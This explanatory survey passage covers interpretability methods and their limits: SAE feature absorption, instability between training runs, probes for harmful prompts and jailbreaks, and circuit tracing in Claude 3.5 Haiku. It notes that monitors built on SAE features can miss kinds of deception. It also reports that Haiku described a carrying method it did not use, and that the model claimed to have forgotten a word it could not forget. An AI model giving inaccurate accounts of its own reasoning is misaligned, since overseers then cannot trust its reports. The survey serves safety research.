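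Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would reach some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set. If so, splitting is fairly harmless, and researchers can choose the level of detail they need. But Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a related, more serious fault in *A is for Absorption*.

"A is for Absorption" examined sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, looking for features that track a token's first letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature had absorbed the general one, because its direction included a little of the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as the main feature was, but about five times as active,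 so it supplied a similar amount. After the researchers removed this component, deleting the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. In a toy example, Chanin and colleagues used four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition at all. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present 5 per cent of the time, occurred only together with another, present 25 per cent of the time. Assume that each feature has a value of 1 and a direction of length 1. If the SAE learns the two separately, their average total activity is

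$$0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$$

The SAE can instead learn a direction that combines them and keep the general feature silent whenever the specific one is present. The combined direction needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the total is

$$0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27$$

Both dictionaries give perfect reconstruction, but the second has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAEs did not eliminate it.

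This makes an inactive feature hard to interpret when checking a model for safety. A feature might respond to most examples of deception but miss a particular kind that has its own feature. Someone who monitored only the general feature would get no warning of that kind, and the examples that activate the general feature most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

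If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the overall similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after rescaling both lists to length 1.)

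For Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42 per cent of about 33,000 features were shared between training runs, compared with 30 per cent of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. These unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

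Bricken and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. They compared dictionaries from two separately trained transformers, and the typical feature's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Their results differ partly because they compared when features are active and allowed several features to share the same match. They also used a smaller dictionary and the older sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that both make SAEs more repeatable. So some of the changes that improved reconstruction made the features less stable.

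The runs might disagree because models have no single correct list of features, or because SAEs are bad at finding one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

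### Google DeepMind's test against simple probes

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs that did not require knowing them. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, SAEs should do about as well as simpler methods, or better, on some practical task that people already cared about.

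The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to test how well probes could detect harmful user requests. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at one layer, with probes limited to one or a few SAE features. They expected the ordinary probe to do well on prompts like those in its training set. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, they expected the SAE probes to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

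The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had 1,014 of the same kinds. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a harmful request contained. A third set of 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and had jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

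The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, SAE probes fit the training set and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

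The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the information. When the team fitted ordinary probes to the SAE's output instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

This result was a surprise in the sense defined earlier, although the team reported its prediction along with the outcome. The team could not tell what had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The relevant features may also have been missing from the dictionary or badly learned. Or the dictionary may have represented accidental patterns in the data as cleanly as meaningful ones, so that using few features did not guard against relying on the accidental ones.

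Other groups were getting similar results, so the evidence against SAEs did not rest on one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other probes on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, SAE probes won only rarely, mainly when many of the labels were wrong and perhaps when data was scarce. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. One exception was an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, which found a slight advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the way the study combined information from the whole prompt. The DeepMind team still concluded that the field had probably overinvested in SAEs, and gave research on them lower priority.

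### When nobody knows what to look for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these were the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already chosen, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown ones, such as what is biasing a model's outputs or which property predicts a health outcome.

Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64 text. Two responded to letters and to digits, but they could not explain the third until they noticed that it responds to strings that decode into readable text, a distinction they had not thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues found an example more relevant to safety. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its prompt, and the model replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict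 was active just before the answer. When they increased the feature's activation, the model instead gave the word and replied that it could not forget it.

An SAE improved even the DeepMind test by revealing a flaw in the data. An SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating the team's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would probably have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

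Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar faults in a dataset, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. But building a probe requires labelled examples, while an SAE can be useful when a researcher has a single odd transcript and no labels. Templeton and colleagues also compared SAE features with directions calculated from the same few examples they had used to pick out the features. They could not interpret the calculated directions, most of which failed to steer the model as intended. Probes did far better at DeepMind, where researchers had thousands of examples.

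SAEs therefore count as a major advance. They let researchers study what a large model represents without choosing the concepts in advance, as probes require. Their results are incomplete, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for ruling anything out.

Anthropic uses them in much this way. According to its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, its researchers typically start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that are active there, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts, or trace how they affect the output. The important features are hard to find because an ordinary SAE lists active features separately for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of them, many related to syntax or exact wording.

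A newer variant averages the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation before passing it to the SAE. In one test, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE related to digits and arithmetic, while those of the averaged version related to wrong answers in number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they were less precise. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features. Anthropic describes this work as preliminary.

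Features with similar labels can also have different effects. In May, Anthropic reported on two features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both seemed to mean "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect because it mainly helped to write colour codes. The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similarly labelled features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer.

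Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. Adding which later features each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output tokens each one makes more likely improved it to 0.355. There were few groups, and the team had chosen them to be confusing. Still, researchers have usually labelled features from the texts that activate them, and for these features that method was little better than guessing at what they do.

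### One direction per feature?

As the toy models predicted, much of what a network represents can't be found by looking at single neurons. In a sample of SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. The number and sparsity of the features are weaker evidence, because researchers set the size of the dictionary and train for sparsity. The features' effects on the model's output are better evidence, because Bricken and colleagues did not use the output to train their SAE. Their feature for Arabic script made Arabic script more likely, though nothing in the training required it to. They became more confident that some version of superposition is real.

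The arrangement of the features matched the predictions less closely. In the simplest toy networks, features spread out evenly, whereas SAE features form tight clumps of related ones. Bricken and colleagues wrote that their earlier picture "was missing something crucial". Correlated features had already produced some clustering in the toy networks, but the team suspected that similar effects on the output matter more. For example, the base64 features for letters and for digits predict nearly the same next tokens, so their directions would be expected to be similar. The toy networks that stored features had no such shared effects, because their only task was to reproduce their input.

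The prediction most in doubt is that each feature has its own direction. Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that some features need several dimensions, which would explain why they keep splitting. If so, it may not be meaningful to ask how many features there are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) provides some support for this. Across many SAEs, the features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. But they weren't simply noise, because together they reflected subspaces of a few dimensions that did reappear. Each run seems to describe the same subspaces using different directions.

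These results don't prove that language models lack a definite list of features. SAEs failed to recover many features correctly even when Chanin and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues built the data from known ones. Either way, Elhage and colleagues' plan to rule deception features out of certain circuits needs a complete list, and SAEs have not produced one.

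## How much of a model's computation can be traced?

A complete list of features would not show how a model computes one feature from another. It is hard to work this out with sparse autoencoders, because each one describes the activations at a single point in the network. The MLP layers between two such points have neurons that respond to sums of many inputs, so how much one feature affects a later one depends on everything else that is active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the MLP layers with parts that are easier to follow, building on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues.

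### A stand-in for the model

The replacement parts are transcoders. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using a few active features from a large dictionary. The Anthropic team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

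$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activity of the features that read from it, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a sparsity penalty.

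Cross-layer transcoders give shorter results because their features can write to many layers at once. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, which ordinary transcoders can show as a chain of separate features. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer.

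The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for each model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent on the research model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku.

The team replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder to make what it calls a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. The best replacement for the research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

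To study a single prompt, the team corrects the replacement model so that it gives exactly the same output as the original. For each MLP layer, they add the difference between the real output and the predicted one as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

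### From a graph to an explanation

With all this fixed, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The first factor is how active $s$ is. The second is the strength of the connection on this prompt, summed over every path through the residual stream and the attention heads. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace the errors to their causes.

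Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The team rescales the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiplies along every path to the output. Suppose the output gets 60 per cent of its input from feature B and 40 per cent from feature C, while feature A supplies half of B's input and a quarter of C's. The influence of A is then

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$$

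Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence. The usual settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for. On one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they change the activity of a group of features in the original model, often to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the experiment keeps the same attention patterns. Researchers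 learn more from whether the change continues from B to other features and the output.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which ones activate each feature. For "36+59=", the graph has two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer. In this route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the exact last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

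The feature for the pair of endings acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. A model needs some such intermediate step, because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $f(a,b)$ is that input, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

No feature can detect a sum in a single step. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes to the input separately, so these two inputs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter must then be positive too, so the feature (with a threshold of zero) would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

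The interventions mostly supported the graph, though it did not predict the exact answers. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route collapsed, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it predicts 92 for the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

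Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same circuit in unexpected places. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The model can get the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When they swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Yet when they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the graph does not show.

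Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line, though they had expected it to choose one only on reaching the line's end. When Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacked the features.

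### Where the traces stop

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does.

Freezing the attention patterns causes many of the failures. A graph can show what an attention head copied from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not how induction heads found the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers could explain this in two-layer models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the new method is a step backwards in this respect. On multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows the model copying the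 letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option.

Sometimes the error terms contain everything a researcher wants to trace. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can determine the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku made up an answer about someone, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive.

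The replacement may also work differently from the original. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model (rank correlation 0.72). But when the team disturbed both the original and its corrected replacement, the changes were similar one layer later and increasingly different after that. Merging features across layers probably contributes to this difference. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph leaves this out.

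When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. Validation takes additional time. The transcoder has to be trained first, and the team estimates this would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip for an open model with 9 billion weights. Anthropic released tools for tracing open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so other groups can make their own graphs.

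For safety, the gaps in what can be traced matter more than the speed of progress. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### Counting along a curve

Attribution graphs treat features as separate units, each with its own direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a computation that looks needlessly complicated when represented this way. When a text has lines of a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku puts the line breaks in the right places, even though its input is tokens without character counts. To do this, it has to count the characters on the line, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

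The team found ten features for the character count. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The team also averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. The curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because one number gives the position along it, even though it bends through several dimensions.

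A curve is a good compromise. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the activations became very large, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also makes comparison possible. On a straight line, the dot product of a count $i$ and a line width $k$ is proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are close. Now imagine the counts spaced around part of a circle, with count $i$ at angle $i\theta$. The dot product becomes

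$$\cos\big((i-k)\theta\big)$$

which is largest when the count equals the width. If an attention head rotates the counts by a further $5\theta$, the peak moves to the point where five characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do much the same thing. Each head peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. A single head might respond equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, while several together can distinguish them.

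The team confirmed that Haiku uses the curve by replacing the activations in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. The heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. The team used this to disrupt the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect.

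Together, the ten features still reproduce the curve quite closely, and dictionaries of different sizes divided it up in much the same way. But they split one quantity into ten pieces with many interactions among them, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The order of the points along the curve carries the information here, unlike in the simplest toy models, where the features were unrelated and their arrangement only kept interference low. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985), so it would not have revealed that the model stores the count along a curve.

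The simpler description was hard to find. The team's first attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to look for, and the features later gave them the clue. They could then map the curve because character count, unlike something such as an intention to deceive, is a known number that they could vary at will. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in three open models with up to 9 billion weights. It found them where the model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. Tasks that combined information from different positions, or depended on meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

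### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders imitate what a layer does, so they can produce the right output through a different computation from the layer's. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into components that add up to the originals, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms, because training puts the mechanisms there.

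The original version was attribution-based parameter decomposition, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It estimates how much each component contributes on an input, keeps only the top few, and trains the components so that those few reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged it impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses smaller pieces. It writes each table of weights $W$ as

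$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. A helper network estimates how important each component is for the current input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,\xi_c$$

where $\xi_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with $g_c = 1$ stays as it is, while one with $g_c = 0$ can shrink by any amount. If the output stays the same, the model did not need the components that shrank.

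However, random shrinking is a weak test. Suppose the helper network marks 100 components as unimportant, but half of them each add 1 to some output and the other half each subtract 1, so they cancel out. Shrinking them at random typically changes the output by only about 3, because most of the changes cancel too. Removing only the 50 that subtract would change it by 50, so the components do matter.

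In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for such damaging combinations during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also describes a new penalty that encourages simpler components. Earlier versions had worked mainly on toy models, but Goodfire used VPD to decompose a whole language model, though a very small one with 67 million weights. The decomposition includes the attention layers, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained. Goodfire also built attribution graphs from the components and interpreted parts of them.

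Researchers disagree about whether this method will scale. In announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, treats VPD as the state of the art but reports that earlier work succeeded only on a four-layer toy model and that the components became uninterpretable in larger models. A working decomposition of a larger model would answer this criticism, which comes from a rival with an interest in finding faults. In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter also expects Goodfire's method to struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them on every token.

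### Training models to have small circuits

OpenAI took a different approach by training models to be easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, which limits how widely a concept can be spread across the network.

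To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when they froze every other part at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

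One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or a single channel and an edge is a single weight. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

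A circuit for nested lists in Python shows how an explanation this complete can predict a model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head measures the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. In simplified numbers, a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with one scores 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens scores only 0.05, so the model should close it with just one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it does. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a method like the sparse model's.

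However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team has struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It does not expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model. The team also chose the three circuits it explained by hand because they looked simple, and explaining each one took a researcher about a day. The circuit for nested lists was harder to isolate than its size suggests, because its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

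Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse counterparts of large models for narrow but important subjects such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

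A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### How the methods compare

| | Circuit tracing | Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model | 67 million weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
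| Evidence of faithfulness | Same next token on 50% of harder prompts (18-layer research model); 0.72 correlation with effects of removing features | Training tests the output against the most damaging removals it can find | Circuit performs the task alone; removing it ruins performance |
| Human effort | 1–2 hours per graph when it works, plus validation | Researchers interpreted parts of graphs for some prompts | About a day per circuit, for three simple tasks |
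| Cost in capability | None, since the original stays unchanged | None, since the original stays unchanged | 100–1,000 times the computation for the same ability |

The faithfulness figures can't be compared directly, because the 50 per cent comes from replacing every MLP layer at once on varied text, while the sparse circuits only had to perform one narrow task each. Gao and colleagues also point out that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test, and they think full confidence in the circuits will require a stricter one.

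The hours are also hard to compare because an attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, whereas a sparse circuit explains a model's behaviour on every prompt of a certain kind. Ameisen and colleagues would like connections that hold across all prompts, but most of those they extracted were difficult to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large connection weights even though the two features are never active together. The toy models predicted this interference, which affects the explanation as well as the model.

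Circuit tracing counts as a major advance under the definition used here because it gave researchers a testable account of the intermediate steps a commercial model took to reach an answer, on perhaps a quarter of prompts. VPD and weight-sparse training are harder to classify. With them, researchers can explain how every relevant weight contributes, which is more demanding, but so far only in small research models. The 2021 framework was also limited to small models, so if it counts as a major advance, there is some reason to count these two methods as well.

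## Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight-sparse training because they believed that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped establish that belief by co-writing *Zoom In*, but in an October 2026 essay he argues that it is mostly mistaken. He thinks that he and others misread the best-known examples of tangled neurons, and that researchers can study networks directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

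### Two famous examples, reread

The classic example of a polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, according to a Chinese report on the essay, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The V-shape explanation therefore predicts how the neuron responds even to pictures with no cat or car in them.

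He blames the old reading on feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many images of cats and dogs, so the artificial images filled with whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team now keeps the adjustments close to the way real images activate the network. They also look at what suppresses a neuron most.

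The other example is a circuit from *Zoom In*. A neuron in one layer detects cars, and its signal seemed to spread across several dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing "car" in a spare combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Superposition depends on this recovery. In the toy models, overlapping directions are useful only because the network can recover each feature from the mixture.

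Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network uses this combination. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team traced the connections, disabled some of them, and found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The signal then continues into circuits for both cars and dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata has never seen another, published or not.

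If he is right, the field has lost its clearest early evidence of superposition in a real network. The toy models still show that superposition can be efficient, because they didn't rely on these examples.

### Retraining the image model

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly interpret all of them. In smaller versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

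In a harsher test, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two detected circles.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. The toy networks overlapped only rare features, and dropped or merged common ones. Curves and circles occur in nearly every photograph, so we should expect merging here based on the toy results too. The versions of different sizes are a better test, because later layers detect rarer things.

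Some neurons do respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it first detected, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked its least legible neurons, he found that they had also extended to related things.

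The idea needs a strict test, because a chain of associations can connect almost anything. Leiphone describes an image neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to green broccoli. Cammarata watched some neurons grow, which is much better evidence than making up a connection afterwards. But someone monitoring a model needs to know every branch of a neuron, and they can't tell where the next branch will grow from an explanation of the existing ones.

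### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. They refer to poles, which exist because neurons in most current language models have two sets of input weights. If $x$ is the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If $g \cdot x$ is 3 and $u \cdot x$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. Changing the 2 to −2 gives about −5.7, and changing the 3 to −3 gives only about −0.3. The neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and these are called its two poles.

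Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. Earlier figures were far lower:

| Study | Model | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One layer with 512 neurons | One person's blind rating of each neuron, out of 14 | Median of 0 |
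| OpenAI project started by Cammarata, 2023 | GPT-2, released in 2019 | Whether an automated description predicted the neuron's activity | About 1.7% interpretable on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Whether each pole has one main job, allowing related offshoots | About 90% |

Better tools explain some of the difference. According to Leiphone, the new methods made the original InceptionV1 much easier to read. But tools can still make neurons look messier than they are. One neuron in the audit detects references to the *Titanic*, but the tool also assigned it unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier words.

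The models have changed too. The retrained InceptionV1 is the best evidence that design matters, since its size and data stayed the same. A language model with 512 neurons also has few neurons for the many features it represents, which favours polysemantic neurons, as in Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron example.

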